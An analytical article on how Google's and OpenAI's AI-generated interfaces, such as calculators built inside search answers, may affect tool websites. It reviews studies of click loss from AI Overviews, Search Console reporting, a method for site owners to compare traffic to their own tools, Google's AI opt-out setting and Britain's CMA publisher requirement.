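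An exam quiz depends mostly on its questions and answer key. Southern expected education websites to face the most immediate competition, and Google can make up for the data it lacks by using other companies' content. Its practice quizzes use content from The Princeton Review and three other companies. Private data therefore protects a test-prep site only as long as no one else supplies Google with similar data. If the answer key is wrong, a student can complain to the company behind the questions, provided Google names it. If the quiz is on a subject outside those partnerships, the student can probably complain only to Google.

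A salary benchmark shows people what others in their job earn. The arithmetic is often just a median (the middle value when the salaries are in order), but the site needs thousands of salaries from workers or employers. Google could build a rough version from government statistics on pay by occupation and region, but it couldn't work out what accountants with five years' experience earn at small firms in Leeds unless somebody had published the figure. The model might display a figure anyway, and a user would have no practical way to check it. A good salary site states how many salaries it used and when it collected them, so users can see if the sample is tiny or out of date and complain to the site.

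Tax tools are harder to class as formulas or data, because the rules are public but keep changing. Pilkington (2026), in *Which Tool Pages Are Most At Risk From AI Overviews?*, puts VAT calculators among the easiest tools to rebuild. A model can work out the price before tax with only the tax rate and one division. The standard rate of VAT, Britain's sales tax, is 20%, so a price of £120 including VAT is divided by 1.2 to give £100 before tax, and the other £20 is VAT.

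Income tax has many more conditions. In England, the tax-free allowance of £12,570 shrinks by £1 for every £2 that someone earns above £100,000. At a salary of £110,000 the allowance is £7,570, and a tool that missed this rule would underestimate the year's tax by £2,000. A tax website needs staff who read each year's changes and update the calculator. A generated tool can look up the rules every time, so it could be more current than a neglected website. It could also take last year's figures from an old page.

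Some tax-software companies promise to pay penalties caused by errors in their calculations, which gives them an advantage over a generated tool. Free calculators rarely come with such a promise. More often they carry a notice that the results are only estimates, and users bear most of the risk, much as they would with Google's version.

### Google doesn't need to copy a calculator

Pilkington, a British search consultant, argues that website owners should ask whether their tools do anything that Google couldn't work out for itself. She thinks many owners are mistaken to worry about Google taking their calculators, because the model writes new ones. On this view, hiding a calculator's code gains its owner very little.

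Her examples of safer tools include regional price benchmarks and cost estimates based on a company's records of ten years of projects. She also mentions compliance thresholds for a particular sector, but many of those come from published regulations, which Google can find. A company's own data can be just as easy to find if the company publishes it. For example, a salary site might publish the median pay for each job to attract visitors from Google, but the model can read those pages too and build a tool around the figures. The data protects the site only if it is used in the site's tool without being published, and holding data back leaves the site with less to attract visitors from search.

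This complicates Southern's advice that agencies think twice before proposing an ordinary calculator and favour tools that use a client's private data. Such tools are harder to reproduce, but the client has to decide how much of the data to make public. Publishing regional averages and keeping the individual records for the tool might be a reasonable compromise.

Some of the free tools that software companies offer would be easier to replace than others. In seconds, a model could write a grader that scores a headline by its length and choice of words, because it would use advice that anyone can look up. A grader that compares a customer's emails with a million others needs the results of those other emails. Both might bring in the same number of sign-ups today, but the company has much more reason to keep investing in the email grader.

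### Websites as suppliers to Google's interface

Slobodan Manic, a website consultant, describes a different threat in *Generative UI in Search Ends the Page-as-Destination Era*, his response to Google's announcements of May 2026. He argues that a website's data becomes a component in an interface that Google designs. Visits then matter less than whether Google used the site's data and whether the button beside it leads to that site or another. For example, a hotel's prices could appear in a generated comparison with a booking button that goes to a travel agency.

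Pilkington and Manic are mostly thinking of different tools when they seem to disagree about whether Google uses a website's work. The model can make a loan calculator without using anything from a website, but to make a table of this week's loan rates, it has to get the rates from one.

Manic connects generative UI with a Google patent on AI-generated landing pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Patent* (2026) describes a system that writes a page for a particular user and sends them there instead of to the company's own page. Companies patent many things they never release, so the patent suggests that Google is interested in the idea, not that it plans to release it. Manic also overstates the effect when he writes that the user "never lands" on the website, because AI Overviews still link to their sources and ordinary results remain below them. He advises that structured data (labels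 in a page's code that identify things like prices) is the only way into a generated layout, which goes beyond Google's eligibility rules for AI Overviews.

In *Generative UI Could Turn Google Into Your Booking.com*, Manic (2026) returned to the subject in October, after OpenAI had also begun to build answers as interfaces. He compares the decision businesses now face with the one hotels made about Booking.com. A hotel that lists its rooms there reaches travellers it would otherwise miss, but it pays commission and has less direct contact with its guests. A hotel that stays out keeps the full room price but has to attract guests on its own.

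The comparison to hotels on Booking.com suits a lender or a test-prep company better than a calculator site. Booking.com has to make deals with hotels because it can't create rooms itself, but Google can create a mortgage calculator without anyone's help, so the owner of an existing one has little to bargain with.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI introduced its equivalent, Intelligent UI, with GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a conversation can include calculators, bill splitters, games and diagrams, and ChatGPT can choose automatically between these and plain text. Paying customers got the feature first, and the rollout to free users began the next day. Google had taken nine months to expand its generated interfaces from American subscribers to free access worldwide.

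Free users get GPT-6 Luna, while most paying customers use GPT-6 Sol, so the tools may differ in quality. ChatGPT can also start its answer while it is still thinking or searching, so people have something to read while they wait.

A calculator in ChatGPT reaches people who have already gone to ChatGPT, much as one in AI Mode reaches people who have chosen AI Mode. The ChatGPT calculator doesn't appear when someone types "loan calculator" into Google. Its effect on websites is likely to be slower and harder to see, because a person who asks ChatGPT to split a restaurant bill may not run a search.

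OpenAI's other recent features also weaken the idea that websites have the data and AI companies have only the formulas. Users in the United States can connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, and since September OpenAI has been extending access to Experian credit scores to its American Plus and Pro subscribers. Most mortgage websites have to ask visitors to type in their income and estimate their credit score. OpenAI doesn't describe a loan calculator that fills itself in from connected accounts, but if it built one, ChatGPT would have the borrower's private data as well as the formula. It would still need lenders to supply real quotes.

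### Accuracy, trust and repeat use

Calculator sites have published few replies to Google's announcement. Omni Calculator's tests of chatbots come closest to one, and they support the argument that these sites can compete on accuracy, at least with complex calculators.

A fixed calculator has an advantage that grows with use. Suppose 2% of generated calculators contain a serious mistake, which is an invented figure but not an absurd one. Someone who generates a new calculator every month for a year would then have this chance of getting at least one bad one:

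1 − 0.98^12 = about 22%

An established calculator can be wrong too, but once its owner corrects it, it stays correct until someone changes the calculator or the rules change. It has usually had many thousands of users, any of whom could have reported a mistake.

People who often use a tool also want to find the same boxes in the same places. Hall, in *Generative UI Is Three Things. Only One Ships*, objects that Google's experiment produced something different on every page refresh, and doubts that more computing power will fix this. Leviathan and colleagues report that a company can configure their system to give every result the same style. This solves part of the problem, but it doesn't guarantee consistent calculations, since two loan calculators with identical colours could still treat fees differently. Google Cloud itself regards traditional interfaces as more consistent and better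 suited to a business's core workflows.

A bookkeeper who uses a VAT calculator every day probably has it bookmarked and doesn't search for it, so Google can't show them a generated one instead. An adviser who has to show a client where a figure came from can link to an established calculator, but an interface generated for one query may be gone the next day. These habits help a site keep its regular users but do much less to bring in new ones. New users often arrive by searching Google for "VAT calculator" and have no particular loyalty to any site, so if they need the sum only once, a plausible tool at the top of the page may be good enough.

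PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026) reports that Booking.com's owner is betting on completing the booking after AI has recommended a trip. A lender-comparison site could make the same bet, because borrowers still need a loan after using a calculator, but a site that offers only calculators has no transaction to rely on.

Customers seem to be in no hurry to let AI handle payment. Radisson and Motel 6 launched ChatGPT apps in July 2026, but neither app accepts payment (Constantin, 2026, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*). Constantin also cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy things for them. People are probably more relaxed about letting AI build a calculator, because a mistaken purchase costs them money immediately.

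### How far the boundary has already moved

Southern himself warned that the division between formulas and data wouldn't stay fixed. He pointed to the mini apps that Google promised in May, which would weaken the claim that a generated tool disappears after use. ChatGPT already saves one simple kind of tool, the interactive flashcards it has made since September, so that students can practise with them again. A habit tracker or savings planner also needs to be saved, but its data changes more often and would be worse to lose.

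A login protects a tool less than it may seem to, because many people are already signed in to Google or ChatGPT. Protection depends on the information behind the login, such as a customer's bank balance or an employee's real salary at a payroll service. Google can't generate this information, but users may be willing to share it, as people who connect their accounts to ChatGPT already do.

Connections to outside companies are also becoming more common. TechWyse's *Google Brings Generative UI Into AI Overviews* notes that AI Mode can already connect directly to other companies' apps. In August, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Americans could book hotels in AI Mode, with the hotel remaining the merchant of record (the business that legally makes the sale). A month later, *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel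 Booking* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google would move these bookings to an open standard over the coming months. A hotel could then connect without building a separate system for Google.

None of this is generative UI, and Google hasn't announced a generated mortgage tool with live quotes. But hotel booking needs current prices, availability and a completed transaction, and a lender-comparison page adds much the same to a calculator. If lenders made similar connections, a model could show their quotes beside the calculator's sliders and send the borrower to one of them.

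However good its models became, Google would still need lenders to agree to supply quotes, so companies with private data have some control over how soon Google could replace the tools that rely on it. That control is limited because Google wouldn't need every lender. If one refused but its competitors agreed, borrowers would see a working comparison that left that lender out.

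## What is known about lost visits

No published study appears to have measured how many visits generated interfaces take from tool pages such as calculators and converters. The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which AI Overviews made of text and links cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. A working loan calculator might keep more or fewer people on Google than a paragraph about loans does, so the 40% can't be used as an estimate for tool pages.

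### Pew's comparison from March 2025

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of those searches produced an AI Overview.

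People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of those visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Part of the gap could come from differences in the queries. Google showed AI Overviews more often for long queries, for questions, and for queries with both a noun and a verb. Someone who asks why leaves turn red may be happy with any short answer, whereas someone who types the name of their bank wants the bank's website. If Google shows AI Overviews mainly for the first kind of search, searches with AI Overviews will lead to fewer clicks even if the overviews don't change anyone's behaviour.

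Chapekis and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for the length and form of the query and for each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks) were still about half as high with an AI Overview as without one. But the model couldn't include what the person wanted, which is probably the most important difference between searches with and without an AI Overview. The researchers say their data can't establish cause and effect.

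In the model, the gap also seems to depend on the query. Most searches for calculators are short, and for a three-word query the estimated odds of a click were about 46% lower with an AI Overview, compared with about 21% lower for a ten-word question. These estimates are rough because the groups are so narrow.

Pew used results pages from searches it reran on 10 and 11 April, not the pages people had originally seen. By then, Google might have added or removed an AI Overview or changed the links. If someone had clicked a link that no longer appeared, Pew counted them as leaving Google for another site. This probably made both click rates too low and may have obscured the difference between them.

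### Two experiments that hid AI Overviews

An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different queries, because chance decides who sees an AI Overview. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in the two main groups didn't notice any change or weren't sure.

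The extension still recorded when Google had tried to show an AI Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *Searches that triggered an AI Overview* | | |
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to a website | 72% | 54% |
| *Other searches* | | |
| Clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
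| Searches with no click to a website | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38% on the searches that triggered them. On other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* takes its figure of 39.8% from the paper's June revision.

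The effect on all visits from Google was smaller, because only 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. Over the two weeks, the average person who saw AI Overviews made about 16 clicks from searches that triggered them and 35 from other searches. Hiding AI Overviews added about 7.6 clicks to the 16, so AI Overviews removed roughly 13% of all the clicks from Google that websites would otherwise have received.

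AI Overviews at the very top of the page, which were more than 80% of the total, accounted for almost all of the loss. Clicks on those searches fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. AI Overviews further down made no difference, although Google may put them lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. The top-ranked website lost the most, falling from 0.23 to 0.12 clicks per search, so a calculator site that ranks first for "mortgage calculator" is in the most exposed position.

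Google has argued that the remaining clicks are more valuable, because people who click after reading an AI Overview are more interested in the site. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on a website or how often they left immediately. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* adds that people were no more or less likely to go back to their search. The lost visits seem to have been ordinary, including some that would have earned money.

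People without AI Overviews reported being just as satisfied with Google and finding information just as easily. That result may not hold for calculators. People can read a paragraph similar to the missing overview on the first website, but losing a tool that already contains their own figures could be more of a nuisance.

The second experiment, by Wang and colleagues, had 1,100 participants and came out in August 2026. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) summarises it. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to a website by 8.8 percentage points. This figure appears to cover all searches, including those that never had an AI Overview, which would explain why it is much smaller than the 18-point change in the table. Agarwal and Sen's figure for all searches is 10 points, so the two experiments agree well. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026)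 puts the effect in both experiments at about 40% of clicks on searches where an AI Overview appears.

Both teams also sent a group of people to AI Mode for their searches. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this cut the share of searches that led to a website by 18.8 points and raised the use of rival search engines by 11.2 points. Agarwal and Sen counted 0.36 clicks per search in AI Mode, against 0.52 in ordinary search with AI Overviews, but many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found a way around the extension. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode more than most people do. AI Mode seems to send websites fewer visitors per search than AI Overviews do, at least when people haven't chosen it.

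All of Agarwal and Sen's participants used Chrome on a desktop computer and had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in studies. Phones have less room for links, so the effect there could be different.

### Before-and-after studies

Studies that compare clicks before and after AI Overviews arrived can cover much more traffic, but anything else that changed over the same period can affect the result. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Similarweb found that the proportion of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched in the United States. There was no comparison group, so the increase includes the effects of any other changes in news and in Google that year.

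Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, looked at 3,119 informational queries from 42 organisations. MediaPost's *Google AI Overviews Drive CTRs Down* reported that on queries with AI Overviews, click-through rates had fallen since mid-2024 by 61% for ordinary links and 68% for advertisements. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements when they hid AI Overviews, though their participants made so few of these clicks that they could have missed a modest effect. A fall as large as 68% suggests that something besides AI Overviews was also reducing clicks on Seer's queries.

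One likely cause is a change in which queries have AI Overviews. Suppose half of a site's queries have a click-through rate of 2% and the other half 4%, averaging 3%. If Google adds AI Overviews to all the 2% queries, the average for queries without them rises to 4%, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Seer Interactive found a rise of this kind in 2025, from 2.93% to 3.97%, and noted that the queries left without AI Overviews tend to come from people who are going to click.

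The most careful before-and-after study is *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). It compares visits from search engines to the same 499,927 Wikipedia articles in English and German, from December 2023 to December 2024. The study uses these two editions because Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition are in Germany.

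The average English article received 4,222 search visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. But the German articles also lost visits, falling from 624 to 557 a month, or 10.8%. If English articles had followed the German ones, they would have kept 89.2% of their visits. They kept 84.3%, and

0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945

so English Wikipedia had about 5.5% fewer search visits than expected. A comparison with French articles gave 4.8%. Without the German and French articles, someone might have blamed AI Overviews for a loss three times as large.

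The result depends on the assumption that traffic in the different languages would have changed at the same rate without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024, which supports the assumption. However, a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5%, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

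A loss of 5% is compatible with the 40% from the experiments because it is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, most of which involved no AI Overview. If AI Overviews removed 40% of clicks wherever they appeared, they would cause the whole loss by appearing on about one in eight of the searches that lead to Wikipedia.

Some websites may benefit from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after AI Overviews arrived. Google often cites Reddit in AI Overviews for searches where Reddit doesn't rank near the top, so these links can bring people who would not have found it otherwise. A calculator page that already ranks first has less to gain from such a link.

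### From paragraphs to calculators

All of this research concerns text summaries. Pew's data and both versions of the Wikipedia comparison come from 2024 and 2025, and Agarwal and Sen finished collecting data six months before generative UI reached AI Overviews. They don't break down the results by type of query in their April draft, so it has no separate figure even for the effect of text summaries on calculator searches.

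Text summaries probably reduce visits to calculator pages less than visits to articles, because people can't enter their own numbers in a paragraph. A generated calculator could therefore reduce visits to calculator pages more than a text summary does. The difference would depend on whether people trust the generated tool, how long they have to wait for it, and whether Google already had a prebuilt widget in the same place.

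Agarwal and Sen's method could answer the question. An extension could hide the generated tool from half of the participants and leave the text of the AI Overview in place, so that any difference in clicks would come from the tool. Outside researchers would mainly struggle to find enough searches that produce a generated tool, because Google doesn't publish its criteria even for showing an AI Overview (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Google could run the same test on millions of searches without recruiting participants.

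### Google's claims about clicks

Google says its AI features help websites. On 1 December 2026, it announced new reports for site owners in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the announcement's claims that AI features in Search send "billions of clicks to the web every week" and that 50% of the sites whose links appear in those features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

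The first claim is plausible for a product with so many users. Two billion clicks, the minimum for "billions", would be less than one a week for each of the 2.5 billion people who see AI Overviews in a month. But the number doesn't include the clicks people would have made without AI Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw AI Overviews clicked on the cited sources, and those clicks made up about 8% of the total. Websites still received far fewer clicks than when AI Overviews were hidden.

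The share is higher for some sites. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that temporarily opted out of the features to measure how many clicks they brought in. The site may also have received more clicks on its ordinary links during the test, in which case opting out would have reduced its total clicks by less than 21%.

The second claim also means that about half of these sites have a click-through rate in AI features that is no higher than their overall rate in Search. It counts sites, so a hobbyist's page with ten clicks a day has the same weight as a national newspaper. And if an AI Overview stops people from clicking on the ordinary links below it, a site's overall click-through rate in Search falls, which makes its rate in AI features look better by comparison.

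In October 2026, Google's *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode. These changes came after Agarwal and Sen's experiments, so sources may now get more clicks than they did then. No one seems to have independently measured the effect of the changes yet.

Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, checked Google's second claim against the new data on the day the data came out. He reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) that the claim wasn't true of most of the websites he looked at. Between the two periods he compared, Google showed links to every site more often in its AI features, but the click-through rate fell for most of the sites. On a typical site, AI features in Search brought a noticeable minority of the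 clicks.

His findings don't disprove Google's. He says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and he doesn't say how many there were. If half of all sites do better in AI features and half don't, a small group of publishers could easily include more of the sites that don't. News sites also differ from calculator sites in ways that affect the figures. An AI Overview can contain a box of news headlines, where a calculator site would never appear. Google doesn't explain whether its report counts clicks on those headlines. If it does, they may raise some publishers' click-through rates.

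### What Search Console reports

Search Console, Google's free reporting tool for website owners, had no separate report on AI features until June 2026. The first version showed impressions, meaning how often Google had shown a link to the site in an AI feature. Owners could break these down by page, country, device and date. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, the data began on 18 May and didn't distinguish AI Overviews from AI Mode. The report didn't include clicks or queries, and PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports* noted that Google hadn't said whether it would add clicks.

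Google made the reports available worldwide at the end of August, less than two weeks after it announced generative UI in AI Overviews. It began adding clicks and click-through rates on 1 December. Google also announced "query groups", which sort the searches behind a site's AI impressions into topics. It doesn't show individual queries because so many are unique that showing them could compromise people's privacy. Schwartz lists query groups as part of the new release, whereas *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) describes them as still to come, so some site owners may not have them yet.

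| Date in 2026 | What owners could see about AI features |
|---|---|
| June | Impressions, by page, country, device and date |
| End of August | The same reports, now worldwide |
| From 1 December | Clicks and click-through rates, with searches grouped by topic |

None of the published descriptions mentions a way to separate generated interfaces from other AI answers. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* says the company expects the report to cover more features, so Google could separate them later. For now, a link beside a generated mortgage calculator and a link beside three sentences about mortgages each count as one impression.

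Query groups may help a little, since an owner who found a group about loan repayments could run some of those searches and see whether Google generated a tool. But Wilson-Beales points out that the AI figures aren't available through the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect the data, so owners have to view them in Search Console or export them by hand. That makes it harder for outside firms to combine data from many sites.

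### Visits that leave no trace in the AI report

A larger problem is that the AI report only covers searches where Google showed a link to the site. If Google generates a loan calculator without linking to a particular finance site, that search doesn't appear in the site's AI report, even if the searcher would otherwise have used the site's calculator.

When an AI Overview appears, the AI report for a highly ranked site probably has no entry most of the time, because the Overview doesn't cite the site. Liu studied 387,171 results pages with AI Overviews and found that a site with a page in the top ten ordinary results was cited in the AI Overview only 44% of the time. A generated loan calculator may cite even fewer sites, because the repayment formula doesn't need a source.

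The site's ordinary link may still appear below the calculator, in which case Search Console's main report counts an impression without a click, the same as for any other result that someone didn't click. If the person asks for the calculator in AI Mode, there are no ordinary results, and a site without a link there has no record of the search in either report.

The same gap can make a site's figures look better as it loses visitors. In this invented example, Google first shows written answers for a finance site's queries, often with a link to the site. It then replaces many of the answers about repayments with generated calculators that have no link.

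| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| **AI features:** impressions | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Clicks | 400 | 200 |
| Click-through rate | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| **Ordinary links:** impressions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clicks | 5,000 | 4,200 |
| Click-through rate | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| **Total clicks** | **5,400** | **4,400** |
| Overall click-through rate | 4.9% | 4.2% |

The click-through rate in AI features rises from 4% to 5% because the searches that drop out of the report are those where people rarely clicked. Most of the remaining searches are about current loan rates, for which people still want to visit the site. The calculators also reduce clicks on the ordinary links below them. The site has lost 1,000 visits a month, or 19%, but it would count towards the 50% of sites in Google's claim because its click-through rate in AI features is now higher than its rate in Search overall.

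A site's click-through rate in AI features could fall while its visits grow, if Google started to show its link in many more answers. Total clicks are a better measure of what has happened to the site, though they don't explain why. Wilson-Beales similarly says the reports "can't show how much traffic AI has displaced".

### A comparison that site owners could run

Website owners can learn more by comparing their own tools. If generated interfaces are reducing visits to websites' tools, those that use public formulas should lose more than those that need a company's own data. The calculation is the same as in the Wikipedia study, with the data-based tools in place of the German articles.

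The site owner sorts the tools into two groups before looking at their traffic, so that the results don't influence the sorting. A finance site might put its repayment and overpayment calculators in one group and its lender comparison in the other. The owner then adds up the clicks to each group for the eight weeks before 19 August and the eight weeks from mid-September, leaving a gap for the start of the rollout.

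These clicks should come from Search Console's main report, which includes ordinary links and, according to Youngblood in *Google Has Announced They Will be Adding GenerativeAI Performance Reports*, still includes traffic from AI features. Counting clicks by page is better than counting them by query, because Google's *Performance report (Search results)* lists at most 1,000 of a site's top queries and omits rare ones. The long, unusual queries that a generated tool suits best are likely to be rare.

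Suppose these are the results:

| | Clicks before | Clicks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula tools | 50,000 | 40,000 | −20% |
| Data-based tools | 25,000 | 23,000 | −8% |

The difference is 12 percentage points. If the formula tools had lost only 8%, like the others, they would have had 46,000 clicks. They had 40,000, which is 6,000 (13%) fewer than expected. The 8% that both groups lost could be due to anything that affected the whole site, such as fewer people looking for loans.

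The 6,000 missing clicks are the most that this comparison could attribute to generated interfaces if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Several other things could have affected formula tools more:

| Other possible cause | What the owner can check |
|---|---|
| A Google ranking update favoured other calculators | Whether the pages' average position fell |
| More of the searches now have a written AI Overview | Repeated searches, with dated screenshots |
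| Google started to show AI Overviews at full length, pushing links down | The same screenshots |
| Google added a prebuilt widget, as it may have done for character counts | Whether an unusual request changes the tool |
| People now ask ChatGPT to do the calculation | Whether impressions fell along with clicks |
| Demand is seasonal, as with tax and school tools | The same two periods in 2025 |
| The site changed or broke some of its pages | The site's own records |

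Written AI Overviews could explain the whole difference. The share of American searches that show them rose by 28 percentage points in the year to mid-2026, according to Similarweb estimates that Liu cites. If they spread to another 30% of searches for formula tools during the comparison, and cut clicks on those searches by 40%, the tools would lose 12% of their clicks (0.3 × 0.4) even if Google generated no calculators. A shorter comparison would reduce this problem, but it would also give generated interfaces less time to have an effect.

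A fall in impressions could have several causes. People may have stopped searching for the tool, or they may have moved to ChatGPT or to AI Mode, where Google could be generating the same calculator for them.

The comparison can also underestimate the loss. Some people find a site's lender comparison only after using its calculator. If they use Google's calculator instead, the data-based tools lose visits too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. An owner can reduce this problem by leaving out data-based pages that get much of their audience from the site's calculators, although Search Console's counts of clicks from Google already exclude people who move between pages of the site.

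Repeating the calculation for two earlier periods, both before 19 August, would show whether formula tools were already falling behind. If the difference was 10 points in the spring, generated interfaces can't have caused most of the 12-point difference in the autumn. If it was close to zero, the owner can divide the formula tools further by whether the screenshots show a generated calculator for them. A much larger loss among those with a generated calculator, with no change in ranking, would be the best evidence a single site could produce that the interfaces caused the loss.

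## What website owners can block and what regulators require

Website owners can now use a Google setting to withdraw their sites from its AI answers. Google began testing the setting in June 2026 and made it available to all websites worldwide by the end of August. It can protect a tool that depends on a site's own published figures, but it does almost nothing for a calculator based on a public formula, because Google can generate its own version without using anyone's page.

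Regulators in Britain and the European Union are dealing with two separate complaints about Google. Publishers object that it uses their content in AI answers without fair terms, and rival services object that it gives its own services the best places on the results page. The opt-out setting addresses the complaint about content. A generated calculator fits the complaint about favouritism better, but the main EU decision on that subject doesn't cover AI Overviews.

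### What opting out removes

Website owners can exclude a site from Google's AI features with a setting in Search Console. Sites are included by default. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, excluding a site removes its links from these features and stops Google from using its pages to ground the answers. Most content disappears within a day or two, though saved copies can last longer.

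The site also loses all its impressions and clicks from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Search Console's new count of those clicks is an upper limit on the loss, because some of the people who clicked would probably find the site's ordinary link instead.

News publishers may have more to lose by opting out. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* cites NewzDash tracking data showing that some AI Overviews in the United States include Top Stories, Google's box of news headlines. A publisher that opts out might also lose its place in those boxes.

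Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the opt-out setting as a ranking signal outside its AI features. Owners would struggle to check this, since a page that drops in the rankings after opting out may have dropped for another reason. Even if Google keeps its promise, an AI Overview can still appear above the site's ordinary link and take clicks from it.

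Google first offered the setting to some website owners in the UK. It completed the worldwide release on 31 August, according to a company note quoted in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

The setting doesn't stop Google from training its models on a site. Owners limit that with a different control, Google-Extended. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October that Google was adopting another training control, which the internet standards body IETF is considering. A "noindex" tag removes a page from Google Search completely, so the page no longer gets any visits from there.

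An owner can also exclude only part of a site. Search Console lets owners register a directory, such as example.com/rates/, as a property with its own setting. A finance site could therefore exclude its table of loan rates while keeping its calculators in the AI features.

### Why a calculator gains so little

If a mortgage site opts out, Google can no longer quote its explanation of repayments or link to its calculator in an AI answer. But the model can still write a repayment calculator, so the searcher sees the same sliders as before, perhaps with links to the site's competitors.

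The site's calculator page might get 4,000 clicks a month from ordinary results and 200 from links in AI answers. Opting out would then increase its traffic only if ordinary clicks rose by more than 200, or 5%. Some of the 200 visitors may scroll down to the ordinary link, but the others would still have a working calculator in the AI answer, and opting out would give nobody else a new reason to scroll. The site would probably get slightly fewer visits. If Google's AI answers never linked to the page, opting out would change almost nothing.

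A salary site has more to gain from opting out. If it is the only one to publish what accountants earn at small firms in Leeds, Google can't look up that figure for a generated tool once the site has opted out. The model would have to use a broader average or omit the figure, so people who want the precise one still have a reason to visit the site. The site can also keep the figure in ordinary search results, where it attracts visitors.

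This protection is incomplete, because Google could still use the page of a newspaper that quotes the salary site's figures. Google warns that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and may look similar to the excluded site's.

Data that many sites publish is even harder to withhold from Google. If ten sites publish this week's average mortgage rate and one opts out, Google's tool can still get the figure from the other nine, which may pick up the links that site gave up. All ten would have to opt out to deprive Google of the figure, but each would do better by staying in while the others left.

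### What Britain requires

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, decided on 10 October 2025 that Google had "strategic market status" in general search. This status lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are rules on how the company behaves. The CMA proposed a requirement on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June, the day Google announced the opt-out.

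The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it covers calculator sites as well as newspapers. Google must let publishers withhold their content from being used to ground or train its models, in Search and in other products such as Gemini. It may not undermine that choice by ranking or displaying their ordinary results differently, so Google's promise about ranking is also a legal duty in Britain.

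Google must also explain how it uses publishers' content and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with that content in AI features. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), it must take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately and to give people a clear way to reach it. If Google builds a salary tool from one site's figures, a British user should be able to see where the figures came from. Google may have nobody to credit for a loan calculator that uses nothing from a website.

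The requirement is in place, but Google has until early March 2027, nine months from 3 June, to carry out parts of it. Google must let publishers withhold individual pages as well as directories, and PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reported that Google needed the full nine-month implementation period for this.

Several organisations asked the CMA for separate controls for AI Overviews, AI Mode and any future features. They argued, among other things, that publishers may feel they have to appear in AI Overviews because these are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA didn't see a convincing case for more detailed controls at this stage. Google's setting therefore doesn't let owners accept links in written summaries while refusing to supply data for generated tools.

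The CMA expects the requirement to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals with Google. That mainly helps companies whose data Google needs. The CMA also said it will monitor the changes to Search that Google announced on 19 May and work on further measures if publishers need them to get "a fair exchange of value". Google's announcements that day included free generative UI, though the CMA mentions only AI agents by name.

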